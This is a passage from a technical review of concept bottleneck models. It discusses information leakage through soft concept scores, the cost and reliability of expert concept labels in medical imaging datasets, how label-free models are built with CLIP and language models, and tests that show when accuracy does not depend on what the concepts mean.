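| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
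| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, a network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first three rows, limiting the NEC separates meaningful concepts from random ones. But in the last row, the random layer beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. A network trained on birds already arranges its embeddings by species, so even a random direction can separate some species from others. The label predictor can also select the best five of 512 random concepts for each species, out of about 290 billion possible combinations.

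A model with a low NEC can still have leakage, because NEC counts the concepts a model uses but does not measure the information in their values. The cat-and-dog classifier has an NEC of 2, and its concept values convey the species entirely through leakage.

Limiting the NEC has a clearer benefit for explanations. Many CBMs use dozens of concepts per class but show the user only the top five. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only those five concepts' weights in three such models trained on CUB, 49% to 98% of the predictions changed. The same step changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, because that model was trained with an NEC of 5. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) generalises the measure to a "number of contributing concepts" and uses it to limit leakage and the length of explanations.

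### Redundant concepts

A concept is redundant if the others in the set already determine its value. Adding it leaves I(Y; X | C) unchanged, so it can't make an insufficient set sufficient. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, such a concept increases the expected error, because it adds a weight to learn without lowering ε. They advise discarding near-redundant concepts more readily when there are few training examples.

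The effect of a larger set on leakage depends on how the model computes its concept values. Suppose a list contains both "grey wings" and "ash-coloured wings", with the same annotations. CLIP gives the two phrases similar embeddings, so a model that uses CLIP's scores directly gains little information from the second one. Yan and colleagues saw this with phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". Large sets of these phrases preserved less information about the image than large sets of random words, although small sets of the phrases gave better accuracy than small sets of random words.

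A jointly trained encoder can instead use the difference between the two values as a code, as it did with "fur" and "tail". Parisini and colleagues' interconcept score would miss this because the true values share all their information. The score therefore subtracts 1 from a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so it cannot be positive. A user who corrects only one of the two concepts leaves the model with contradictory values.

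Alshami and colleagues measure overlap with a purity score. For each true concept, they find the two predicted concepts that agree with it best, and a larger gap between those two levels of agreement means higher purity. Concepts that almost always occur together would score poorly even in a model that doesn't leak, so low purity can result from either the concept set or the model.

Long lists from language models tend to contain repetition. *GELDA* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for increasing numbers of attributes and estimated how many distinct directions their embeddings covered. For clothing and faces, asking for more attributes in each category soon recovered few additional human labels, while the share of distinct directions fell sharply. For birds, longer lists recovered many more of the human labels but also contained more repetition.

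Variety alone does not make a good set either. Wang and Paschke discard near-duplicate concepts, then compare ways of choosing from the rest. On CIFAR-10, choosing the most dissimilar concepts gave 79.3% accuracy, choosing at random gave 81.3%, and a method that favoured concepts useful for predicting the class gave 92.3%. On the bird data, the most dissimilar concepts beat a random choice, by 61.6% to 57.5%, but the predictive ones were again best, at 65.8%.

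### Arranging concepts in a hierarchy

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model limits how many concepts affect each decision by arranging the classes in a tree. To build the tree, it averages the CLIP embeddings of each class and groups similar classes step by step. Each branching point has its own concepts and small predictor, which gives each branch a probability. A class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, with a small correction for each class.

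To recognise a cat, for example, the model first separates animals from vehicles using concepts such as "fur texture". It later separates cats from similar animals using "rounded facial whisker pads". An ordinary CBM given the same photograph also used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

The second part of Wang and Paschke's proposition says that a tree needs more random concepts than an ordinary CBM. Each of its m nodes needs a number of the order of d, because it solves a different problem and cannot use the other nodes' concepts. If we take "of the order of d" to mean exactly d, then an ordinary CBM with 512-dimensional embeddings needs 512 random concepts and a tree with four nodes needs 2,048. Wang and Paschke argue for the proposition informally and do not prove it. Their experiments with random phrases on CIFAR-10 support the comparison:

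| Random concepts | Ordinary CBM | Four-node tree, same total | Four-node tree, this many per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% | 86.3% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% | 88.9% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% |

A tree with 64 random concepts per node is about as accurate as an ordinary CBM with 64 in all. The tree's protection against leakage therefore comes from giving each decision fewer concept values, and it weakens as the total number of concepts grows. Adding nodes strengthens it. With 60 random concepts, accuracy fell from 88.4% with one node to 71.9% with four and 54.1% with nine.

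Meaningful concepts were not affected in the same way. With 60 such concepts, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an NEC of 7, while two ordinary CBMs reached 90.9% and 91.2% with an NEC of about 57. When Wang and Paschke limited both designs to an NEC of 5, the tree reached 90.7% and an ordinary CBM reached 85.9%.

The advantage is smaller on tasks with many classes. On ImageNet, the tree reached 72.9% with 1,000 meaningful concepts and 69.6% with random ones, so most of its accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant. The design also assumes that the classes form a natural hierarchy, and its concept scores remain soft. For a photograph of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", one of the most active concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean" in the label. They had no true concept values for comparison, so their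 experiments measure how much the tree depends on meaningful concepts, which is only indirect evidence about leakage.

### What the size of a set can show

If a linear encoder produces at least as many independent soft values as the embedding has dimensions, high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are relevant. Having fewer values is not evidence of relevance either, because even a few soft values can leak information. A large concept set does not necessarily cause leakage, since hard concepts with independent training can keep it low however many there are.

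To learn more, a designer has to compare concept sets of the same size. Wang and Paschke calculate the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random concepts with meaningful ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 2% for each of the two ordinary CBMs and 20% for the tree. A gain near zero suggests that the concepts' meanings hardly matter, but a large gain does not rule out leakage, because meaningful concepts can carry extra information too.

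Tapli and colleagues compare concept sets before training by measuring how evenly an image's 100 highest concept scores are spread. The entropy of these scores is low when only a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all the scores are equal. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was smaller on CUB, at 4.31 for the human-annotated attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms. Entropy helps to identify irrelevant concepts but does not measure what information a trained model's concept values contain.

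*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests the trained model more directly by keeping the concept list and shuffling its annotations among the training images. The shuffled annotations contain no information about the images they are assigned to, so a model that relies on them should do no better than chance. The accuracy of a hard CBM and the latent class model fell to or near chance, while a label-free CBM remained almost as accurate as before.

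## Why can practitioners often not choose their concepts?

Comparing concept sets is useful only to designers who can change the set, and many cannot. Expert labels are expensive, someone else may have collected the data, and the factors that determine the label may have no name or may not appear in the input. As a result, the concept set can omit information that the input contains about the label, which makes the set insufficient. The recorded concept values can also be unreliable, so an encoder trained on them is poor even if the concepts are well chosen.

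### The cost of expert labels

A CBM normally needs a value for every concept on every training example, and in medicine a specialist usually has to provide these values. *S-Chain* (2025), which describes a set of annotated medical images, reports that a physician needs about five minutes to annotate one slice of a brain scan. It estimates 600 hours for 12,000 images, although at five minutes each they would take 1,000. Labelling text can be even slower. According to *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), one expert took nearly six months to label the biomedical concepts in 300 abstracts. Neither project built a CBM, but a CBM needs the same kind of labelling.

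*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) describes a skin disease dataset for which a single dermatologist checked 3,886 photographs for 48 concepts, making more than 186,000 yes-or-no judgements. More than half of the concepts were still too rare to use. A simple classifier needed about 50 positive examples before its accuracy levelled off, and only 22 concepts had that many in the larger of the two photo collections, so the paper's CBM used only those. It left out "burrow", for example, which had five images. Burrows are the tracks of scabies mites, so a model meant to recognise scabies would lack an important sign.

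Designers can save money by labelling concepts for only some patients. Ma and Gilhuijs tried this in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) with breast masses and calcifications in mammograms and nodules in lung scans. They trained standard CBMs with concept labels for 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients and averaged the results. For breast masses, the AUC was 0.819 for the diagnosis but only 0.585 for the concepts, where 0.5 is chance. They describe the diagnoses as close to those of an ordinary network. The model predicted the concepts so poorly that its diagnoses probably relied on leaked information, although an average could hide one or two concepts that it predicted well.

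Their own model also uses knowledge of how each concept relates to the diagnosis. It uses this knowledge to set the label predictor's starting weights. For patients without concept labels, it also pushes each concept's average predicted value among benign and malignant cases towards the concept's expected frequency in that group. The average concept AUC for masses rose to 0.716, or to 0.681 when the knowledge came from general radiology instead of the dataset's own annotations. The starting weights mattered most for masses. The concept AUC fell to 0.653 with random starting weights, but was 0.719 without the push towards expected frequencies.

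Pushing predictions towards expected frequencies could also reward leakage. Suppose that 80% of malignant masses and 20% of benign ones have spiky edges. An encoder that recognised malignancy could output 0.8 for every malignant mass and 0.2 for every benign one without using the edges. It would match both frequencies exactly and, if the two groups were equally large, reach a concept AUC of 0.8.

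Cost mainly makes concept sets insufficient, because designers shorten the list or lack examples of rare concepts. It can also make labels less reliable, because a project that can afford only one annotator per image will miss many errors.

### Concepts that someone else recorded

Most researchers use concept labels that already exist. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim et al., 2022) notes that so few large datasets have such labels that researchers are forced to use either CUB or Broden, a collection of everyday scenes and objects.

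The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used come from a study of osteoarthritis. According to Daneshjou and colleagues, the study's detailed findings exist only for images above a certain severity, and they all concern osteoarthritis. Someone who wanted to detect fractures in the same X-rays would have no suitable concepts.

The 18 concepts in HAM10K, the skin lesion data that Parisini and colleagues used, have a different problem, because dermatologists chose them to explain a diagnosis they had already been given. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (moles). They supplied the correct diagnosis, to avoid losing data to misdiagnosis, and asked the dermatologists to explain it by choosing features from a list. Ten features are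 signs of melanoma, such as "grey patterns", and eight are signs of a nevus. One nevus sign is "melanoma simulator", which an annotator could hardly choose without a diagnosis in mind.

This probably explains why Parisini and colleagues' predictor was right 99.9% of the time when given the true values of all 18 concepts. The concept labels partly encode the diagnosis, much as the labels in CUB encode the species. "Melanoma simulator" appears to be missing from their reduced set of ten concepts, which may be one reason accuracy fell.

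Chanda and colleagues trained a model to predict the 18 features from an image and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on melanomas and nevi, was 81%. HAM10K's concept set therefore looks sufficient, but its labels don't reliably record what a dermatologist would see without knowing the diagnosis, as in a clinic. An encoder could learn to recognise nevi in general and output "melanoma simulator". This would not count as leakage, because the concept's true value already contains the information that the lesion is a nevus.

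Recorded concepts can also be harder to predict than the label. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured average precision, which scores how well a model ranks examples, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. The median was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species. The comparison favours the species, because their predictions came from a network trained to classify them, while the concept predictions came from a linear classifier on general-purpose image features.

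### Professional vocabularies

Many professions have a standard vocabulary, and a medical CBM benefits from using terms that its users already know. Radiologists describe breast lesions with the BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) lexicon. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) uses data from 994 women and describes a CBM whose concepts are the lexicon's five properties of a mass: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) combines 20 datasets with 9,941 participants and finds that the margin of a lesion matters most for the diagnosis. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to combine datasets, but a designer who wants to add a term must have every image labelled again.

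Some models restricted to such vocabularies lose little or no accuracy. Chanda and colleagues' model reached 81%, compared with 80% for the same network trained without annotations. Koh and colleagues' knee model also matched an ordinary network. Daneshjou and colleagues turned an existing skin cancer network into a CBM with 22 concepts, and its AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.639. But they fitted the new label predictor to a different set of images, so the concepts may not explain the gain.

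A small gap does not prove that a vocabulary is sufficient, because leakage can also shrink the gap. This objection applies less to Chanda and colleagues' result, because their model's diagnosis depends only on how many melanoma signs it detects. But the model learned those signs from annotators who knew the diagnosis.

Ma and Gilhuijs trained a model with concept labels for 10% of patients, then tested it by replacing every wrong concept prediction with the true value.

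| Task | Diagnosis AUC before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 |

Even when every concept was on the correct side of the threshold, the model was far from perfect on breast masses. This suggests that the descriptors leave out part of what determines malignancy, although Ma and Gilhuijs did not retrain the label predictor on true concept values, which might have improved the result. The figure for lung nodules is probably too high, because both the concepts and the malignancy label came from radiologists' ratings.

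A standard vocabulary can thus make a concept set insufficient, but the shortfall in accuracy was small in these studies. Shared definitions should also make labels more consistent.

### Facts that the input does not show

In Parisini and colleagues' cancer treatment example, the model's input is a tumour biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Nobody can infer that from biopsy concepts alone, such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope).

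For example, suppose that spread alone decides between two treatments. Half of all tumours are high-grade, and 70% of high-grade and 30% of low-grade tumours have spread. Someone who knows only the grade can choose the right treatment 70% of the time, with 0.88 bits of uncertainty remaining about which treatment is right. If the biopsy contains no other information about spread, I(Y; X | C) is zero, so the concept set is sufficient and the encoder has nothing more about spread to leak. The model will still be wrong for 30% of patients, and no other set of biopsy concepts would reduce that error.

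Now suppose the tissue also contains signs that nobody has named, and a network can use them to predict spread with 90% certainty for every patient. The remaining uncertainty about spread is 0.47 bits, so I(Y; X | C) is 0.41 bits and the set is insufficient. A jointly trained encoder can raise accuracy from 70% to 90% by adding information about these signs to its value for tumour grade. As Parisini and colleagues warn, a clinician who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation in a way unrelated to what grade means.

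The last 0.47 bits would have to come from another source, such as a body scan. The designer could give the scan to the model as a second input, or add "has spread" to the concept list. The encoder would often get this concept wrong, but a clinician who had seen the scan could correct it. Espinosa Zarlenga describes interventions as hints of this kind.

Labels can also be unreliable when they depend on facts the image doesn't show. In dermatology, a flat mark is a "macule" if it is smaller than a centimetre and a "patch" if it is larger. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from an image is subjective, so annotators may use different words for the same mark.

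### Tasks that nobody had in mind

People who build a dataset for general use have to choose concepts before they know what others will want to predict. Two dermatologists wrote the SkinCon list before looking at the images, choosing common terms for shape, size, colour and texture instead of the signs of one disease. Two earlier skin datasets, PH2 and derm7pt, each have seven criteria for melanoma, which would be of little use for eczema.

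A general concept list can be used for more tasks, but it may lack the detail that a particular task needs. When Daneshjou and colleagues used SkinCon concepts to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, "scar" counted as evidence against cancer in the label predictor. Yet skin cancers can return near the scar from an earlier operation, and some cancers look like scars. Daneshjou and colleagues suspect that their data contained few such cases. Someone choosing concepts for this task might have included "scar from earlier cancer surgery".

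The AUC of 0.639 does not show how much the list leaves out, because poor concept predictions could also have lowered it. Daneshjou and colleagues did not test a predictor on the true concept values. An unforeseen task can make a concept set insufficient, but it does not affect the labels' accuracy.

### Missing names and disagreement between experts

Experts may describe the same observation differently. Chanda and colleagues explain that dermatologists have no common way to describe melanomas and nevi in magnified images because no diagnostic guidelines exist for telling them apart. Some use metaphors for the patterns, while others use plain descriptive terms.

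In the first part of Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians diagnosed images without help and chose features from the list to explain their answers. The researchers measured the overlap between the features chosen by each pair of clinicians who had seen the same image. They divided twice the number of shared features by the total number of features the two clinicians chose, so the result is 1 for identical choices and 0.5 for two clinicians who each chose two features and shared one. The average was 0.28. Different diagnoses probably account for some of this disagreement, since the clinicians' balanced accuracy was only 66.2%.

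At least two annotators labeled each training lesion, and a feature counted as present if any of them chose it, so one annotator's habits could affect many labels. One annotator chose "melanoma simulator" for most nevi, and it became the model's most common explanation for a nevus. Many of the clinicians who later used the model disagreed with that explanation.

Agreement between annotators can also look better than it is. Independent dermatologists agreed with SkinCon's labels 94% of the time. But annotators marked only about 3.4 of the 48 concepts per image, so two people who marked concepts at random at that rate would agree about 87% of the time, counting the concepts both left unmarked. If the 94% also counts those concepts, it is only moderately better than chance.

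In some datasets, disagreement between annotators is lost when their ratings are converted to yes-or-no labels. In Ma and Gilhuijs's lung data, a nodule is labeled as having spikes if the radiologists' median rating is at least 3, so two nodules with nearly identical ratings can get opposite labels. Ma and Gilhuijs also excluded nodules with a median malignancy rating of exactly 3, which removed many of the most ambiguous cases from the test.

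When people disagree about a concept, its labels are unreliable. The concept set can also be insufficient because some relevant patterns have no names. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that teaching their model to use human features may have removed its ability to find patterns that people don't notice.

### Attributes that are off limits

Privacy or discrimination rules could also keep an attribute out of the concept set, although documented examples for CBMs are hard to find. In a related case, neither of SkinCon's photo collections included the patients' sex, race or age, which limited how closely Daneshjou and colleagues could study errors across these groups. They do not give a legal reason for the omission.

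Leaving an attribute out of the concept set can make the set insufficient, and the model may still use the attribute. For example, if disease risk rises with age and a photograph shows wrinkles, a soft encoder can pass on information about age through the value of another concept.

Practitioners may also have legal reasons to use familiar concepts. Chanda and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation as requiring that users can interpret every decision an algorithm makes, which would mean that a model needs concepts its users understand.

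### How many concepts people can use

Even with unlimited labels, a designer might keep the list of concepts short for the sake of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this by dividing 125 people recruited online into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in each of ten images of scenes. The screen used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible classes, such as "bedroom", and the participants then guessed which class a trained model had predicted. The fourth group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

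Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the true concept values gave the model's class the highest score, so marking every concept correctly would always have led to the right answer. For the concept groups, the last column of the table shows how often the participants' marks led to the right answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Concepts present that participants found | Median time per image | Model's class predicted |
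|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, participants took more time overall but found a smaller share of the concepts. They spent about 1.4 seconds per concept with a list of 32, compared with 2.2 seconds with a list of eight. List length may not be the only cause, because the longer lists may have included concepts that were harder to see.

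Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. From these preferences, Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Nobody had to mark more than 32 concepts, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32.

The participants were not specialists and were explaining someone else's model, so the limit may not apply to a radiologist who works with the same terms every day. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers might accept longer explanations in return for accuracy.

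Later studies tested experts but did not vary the number of concepts. Chanda and colleagues gave 116 clinicians first the model's diagnoses alone and then the diagnoses with explanations. The clinicians' trust and confidence rose with explanations, but their balanced accuracy did not change significantly (72.3% without explanations, 73.2% with them). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The dermatologists' eye movements suggested greater mental effort when they disagreed with the system or when a lesion was complex.

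Shortening the concept list to suit users' limits can make the set insufficient, as cutting CUB to 22 concepts does. With a long list, users will probably overlook some errors and make unreliable corrections.

### Is an insufficient set normal or a reason to stop?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are "the typical case" in real datasets, because labels are costly and designers cannot foresee every future task. He adds that language models cannot fully solve the problem, because using them requires concepts that people can put into words and pretrained models with knowledge of specialised fields.

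Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that label-free CBMs tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and infers that their concept sets lack information that the input contains. Encoder errors or an overly simple label predictor could cause the same gap. Some concept sets, such as those in the knee and melanoma models, do not measurably reduce accuracy. The constraints make it plausible that most sets are insufficient, but he does not count how many datasets have this problem or estimate I(Y; X | C) for them.

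Parisini and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They consider a task not "amenable to a concept-based approach given the dataset at hand" if even flexible predictors cannot reach satisfactory accuracy from the true concepts and no more annotations are available. They call a model interpretable only if people can trace its output to the values of meaningful concepts. Leakage prevents this, which is especially serious when a doctor has to take responsibility for the decision.

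Espinosa Zarlenga gives more weight to accuracy. He cites user studies in which people were unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability, and argues that a partial explanation is still useful. He adds that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This is doubtful for a hard CBM with independent training, because its concept values completely determine its prediction. However, they cannot explain the part of the true label that depends on the missing concepts.

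The two positions overlap. Parisini and colleagues limit their conclusion to the available dataset and accept that some leakage may be tolerable in some uses. Both sides could agree to buy more labels when cost is the only obstacle, and to look for another input when the biopsy contains no information about spread. They disagree about cases where the input contains useful information that nobody can name or afford to label. In those cases, the designer has to choose between a less accurate model and one whose named concepts explain only part of its predictions.

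## Can other models supply the missing concepts?

Pretrained models can list concepts and estimate their values without human annotators, so a designer who cannot afford expert labels can still train a CBM. The choice of concepts is still limited, because people must be able to put each concept into words and a pretrained model must be able to recognise it. The models' estimates are usually soft scores, and recent tests suggest that label-free CBMs get much of their accuracy from information in these scores that has little to do with the concepts' names.

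### How to build a label-free CBM

The usual procedure needs only images, their labels and the names of the classes:

1. A language model proposes concepts for each class. For "crow", it might suggest "black wings", "stout bill" and "harsh call".
2. Filters shorten the list by deleting phrases that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or hardly match any training image.
3. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase by comparing their embeddings.
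4. A concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of an image network. Another filter removes concepts whose scores the layer cannot reproduce well.
5. A linear label predictor learns to predict the class from the concept layer's output. A penalty on non-zero weights keeps the number of concepts per class small.

These are the steps of Label-free CBM (2023). LaBo and post-hoc CBM, from around the same time, skip the fourth step and pass CLIP's scores straight to the label predictor. Discover-then-Name (2024) instead learns the concepts first with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. It treats each direction as a concept and then finds a phrase that matches it, so the designer cannot specify the list in advance.

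Newer models change the scoring or the training. VLG-CBM replaces similarity scores with yes-or-no labels from an object detector, and uses the detector's bounding boxes to discard doubtful labels. Later models add a few expert labels, a non-linear encoder or a second training signal for the label predictor.

The filters miss some unsuitable concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* notes that popular models of this kind contain irrelevant concepts and concepts that no image could show, such as a bird's call, and that these still affect predictions.

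With this procedure, the designer can add a concept by writing a phrase instead of spending months on annotation. But sufficiency depends on the true concept values, which a label-free dataset doesn't include, so the designer cannot estimate I(Y; X | C) by training a predictor on them. The finished model's accuracy is a poor substitute, because soft scores can make a model accurate even when the concepts are irrelevant.

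### How close label-free models come to unrestricted ones

Label-free CBMs are less accurate than ordinary networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga attributes to incomplete concept sets, and the gap persists in newer models. Tapli and colleagues measured it by comparing CBMs that used concepts from GPT-3 with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the same image embeddings.

| Dataset | CBM | CBM with distillation | Linear probe |
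|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation trains the label predictor to reproduce both the linear probe's outputs and the correct labels. The probe's outputs score how plausible each class is, so they are more informative than the correct label alone. The concept encoder finishes training before distillation starts, so distillation cannot add information to the concept values, but it could help the label predictor use information that those values already leak.

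Much of the accuracy gap between a CBM and a linear probe depends on the model that scores the concepts, so the gap doesn't measure how much information the concept list lacks. Tapli and colleagues kept the list for the ImageNet classes and changed only the vision-language model that scored it. With the same image network, accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 90.1%. With the best image network they tried, the CBM reached 96.1% and the linear probe 96.6%, but even a small gap doesn't prove that the list is sufficient.

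Tapli and colleagues identify two other pitfalls in recent label-free models, besides this gap and the problem with purely linear encoders, which a non-linear step partly corrects. Designers have had no way to judge a concept list before training, and they rarely compare different image networks and vision-language models.

Tapli and colleagues propose judging a list before training with the entropy score described earlier, which is low when a few concepts stand out in each image. A second version first averages each concept's score over all images of a class, because a concept can be visible in an image without being relevant to its class. On Places365, this version gave 2.89 for the GPT-3 concepts and 4.55 for terms from Roman law. On CUB, it gave 4.38 for the human-annotated attributes and 4.53 for the legal terms, so the score separates good lists from bad ones much less clearly when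 the classes are similar. Tapli and colleagues warn that the values also depend on the vision-language model, so no single threshold works for all models.

### Do the scores match human judgement?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* tested LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on three datasets with expert labels. Each model received the experts' list of concepts, so poor concept choice could not explain the results. On some tasks, the pretrained models' labels differed considerably from the experts'. The CBMs could often predict the correct class even when their concepts were inaccurate. For example, a model might wrongly detect a necktie in a portrait and use it to decide that the person is a man.

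The study measured concept quality by AUC because accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 2% of images show a concept, a model that always predicts "absent" is 98% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *Measuring What Matters* uses computer-generated robots for which the true value of every concept is known. Their body parts determine, with a little randomness, which of two types they belong to. A language model that could see the robots and a simulated expert each supplied corrections to a CBM. The expert was right 80% of the time on every concept. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections produced only 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, compared with 42% for the expert's.

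The difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The language model's answers about knees were no better than guesses, and this concept most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the results swapped too. Designers in specialised fields face the same risk, because a scoring model may recognise the everyday concepts on a list but fail on the one that determines the outcome.

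A small number of expert labels can improve the scores. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, which estimates a concept's value for a new image from labelled images with similar embeddings. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which helps to choose the images an expert should label next. The resulting model predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs guided only by a vision-language model, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

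This saving may not extend to rare concepts. In SkinCon, five photographs show burrows, so a random 1% of the dataset's photographs would probably include none of them.

### Tests for leakage

CLIP's score for "black wings" depends on the whole image. Suppose the score is usually 0.27 for crows and 0.25 for blackbirds, although both have black wings. A label predictor trained on the scores can use this difference to tell the species apart, as the sequentially trained digit model used its estimate for "is a four". Label-free CBM also rescales each concept's values to a standard spread before it trains the label predictor, which enlarges small differences.

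*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test that shuffles concept scores among the training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a hard CBM did no better than guessing after the shuffle. Label-free CBM was 65.3% accurate with shuffled scores and 64.8% accurate with the correct ones.

A likely explanation is that a layer trained on shuffled scores learns more or less arbitrary directions in the embedding space. With 892 concepts, these directions can preserve most of the embedding, as random concepts do.

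The test required turning off a filter in Label-free CBM that normally removes concepts whose scores the concept layer cannot reproduce. With shuffled scores, the filter would have removed every concept. The result shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. It doesn't show that the concepts in a normally trained model are meaningless, because the filter can evidently detect scores that are complete nonsense.

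Another experiment in the same paper randomly deleted 97% of the concept labels. Label-free CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 64.8% to 62.3%, while a hard CBM's fell from 62.0% to 57.6%. When a simulated user corrected 50 concepts, accuracy fell to 61.2% in the label-free model trained with all the labels but rose to 64.0% in the hard one. CLIP supplied the "correct" values, so disagreement between CLIP and people cannot explain the label-free model's drop after correction.

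*Measuring What Matters* found similar effects with true concept values. The next table gives label accuracy before and after the concepts were corrected. The robot models corrected concepts only for images where a correction seemed likely to change the answer.

| Data | Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | List and labels from simulated annotators | 77.6% | 85.7% |
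| Robots | Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Robots | List from a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species (CUB) | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species (CUB) | Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from a single training run. They use each photograph's original attribute labels, without the majority vote that makes CUB's concept set sufficient. The label-free model was more than twice as accurate as the model with human labels before correction, but far less accurate than it after correction.

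To find out why corrections did harm, the researchers "corrected" the robot models with the models' own answers. They replaced a label-free model's score with a standard high value if it indicated that a concept was present, and with a standard low value otherwise. This removed the exact score without changing any answer. With CLIP's labels, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 points when the true values replaced the scores. With the language model's list, it fell by 7.8 points in both cases. CBMs trained on the annotators' labels lost no accuracy when corrected with their own answers.

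Most of the harm therefore came from losing the exact scores. Some of the lost information may have been useful, since a standard value also removes how uncertain the model was. But a user who sees only "present" or "absent" cannot tell what the label depended on.

### Why a leakage score near zero can mislead

*Measuring What Matters* also reports concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL) scores for four designs trained on the annotators' list of robot concepts. Each result comes from one training run.

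| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based CBM looks almost free of leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts. Its concept values therefore don't need to carry extra information, and the leakage scores measure only those values. A user who read the concepts as an explanation would be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

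The model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label until a user corrects one. When CLIP labelled the concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the predicted label depends on the concept values.

### Looking for a missing concept in a pretrained model

The methods so far start from a list of words. Another approach is to search a pretrained model's embeddings for signs that the list is missing concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for hidden concepts that make the relations between known concepts inconsistent.

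In their example, a traveller believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But when the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which the traveller cannot explain without the missing concept of depth.

In general, two concepts that both rise, or both fall, with a third would be expected to rise and fall together. If they move in opposite directions instead, the three are "frustrated", a term borrowed from physics. For known concepts r and l and a hidden concept j, the condition is

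sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj),

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the hidden one. In the traveller's case, Z_rl is negative. Both distances shrink with depth, so S_rj and S_lj are also negative and their product is positive.

To detect frustration, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same embeddings:

- A CBM supplies a direction q in the embedding space for each known concept.
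- A sparse autoencoder supplies many unnamed directions d, which are candidates for the hidden concept.
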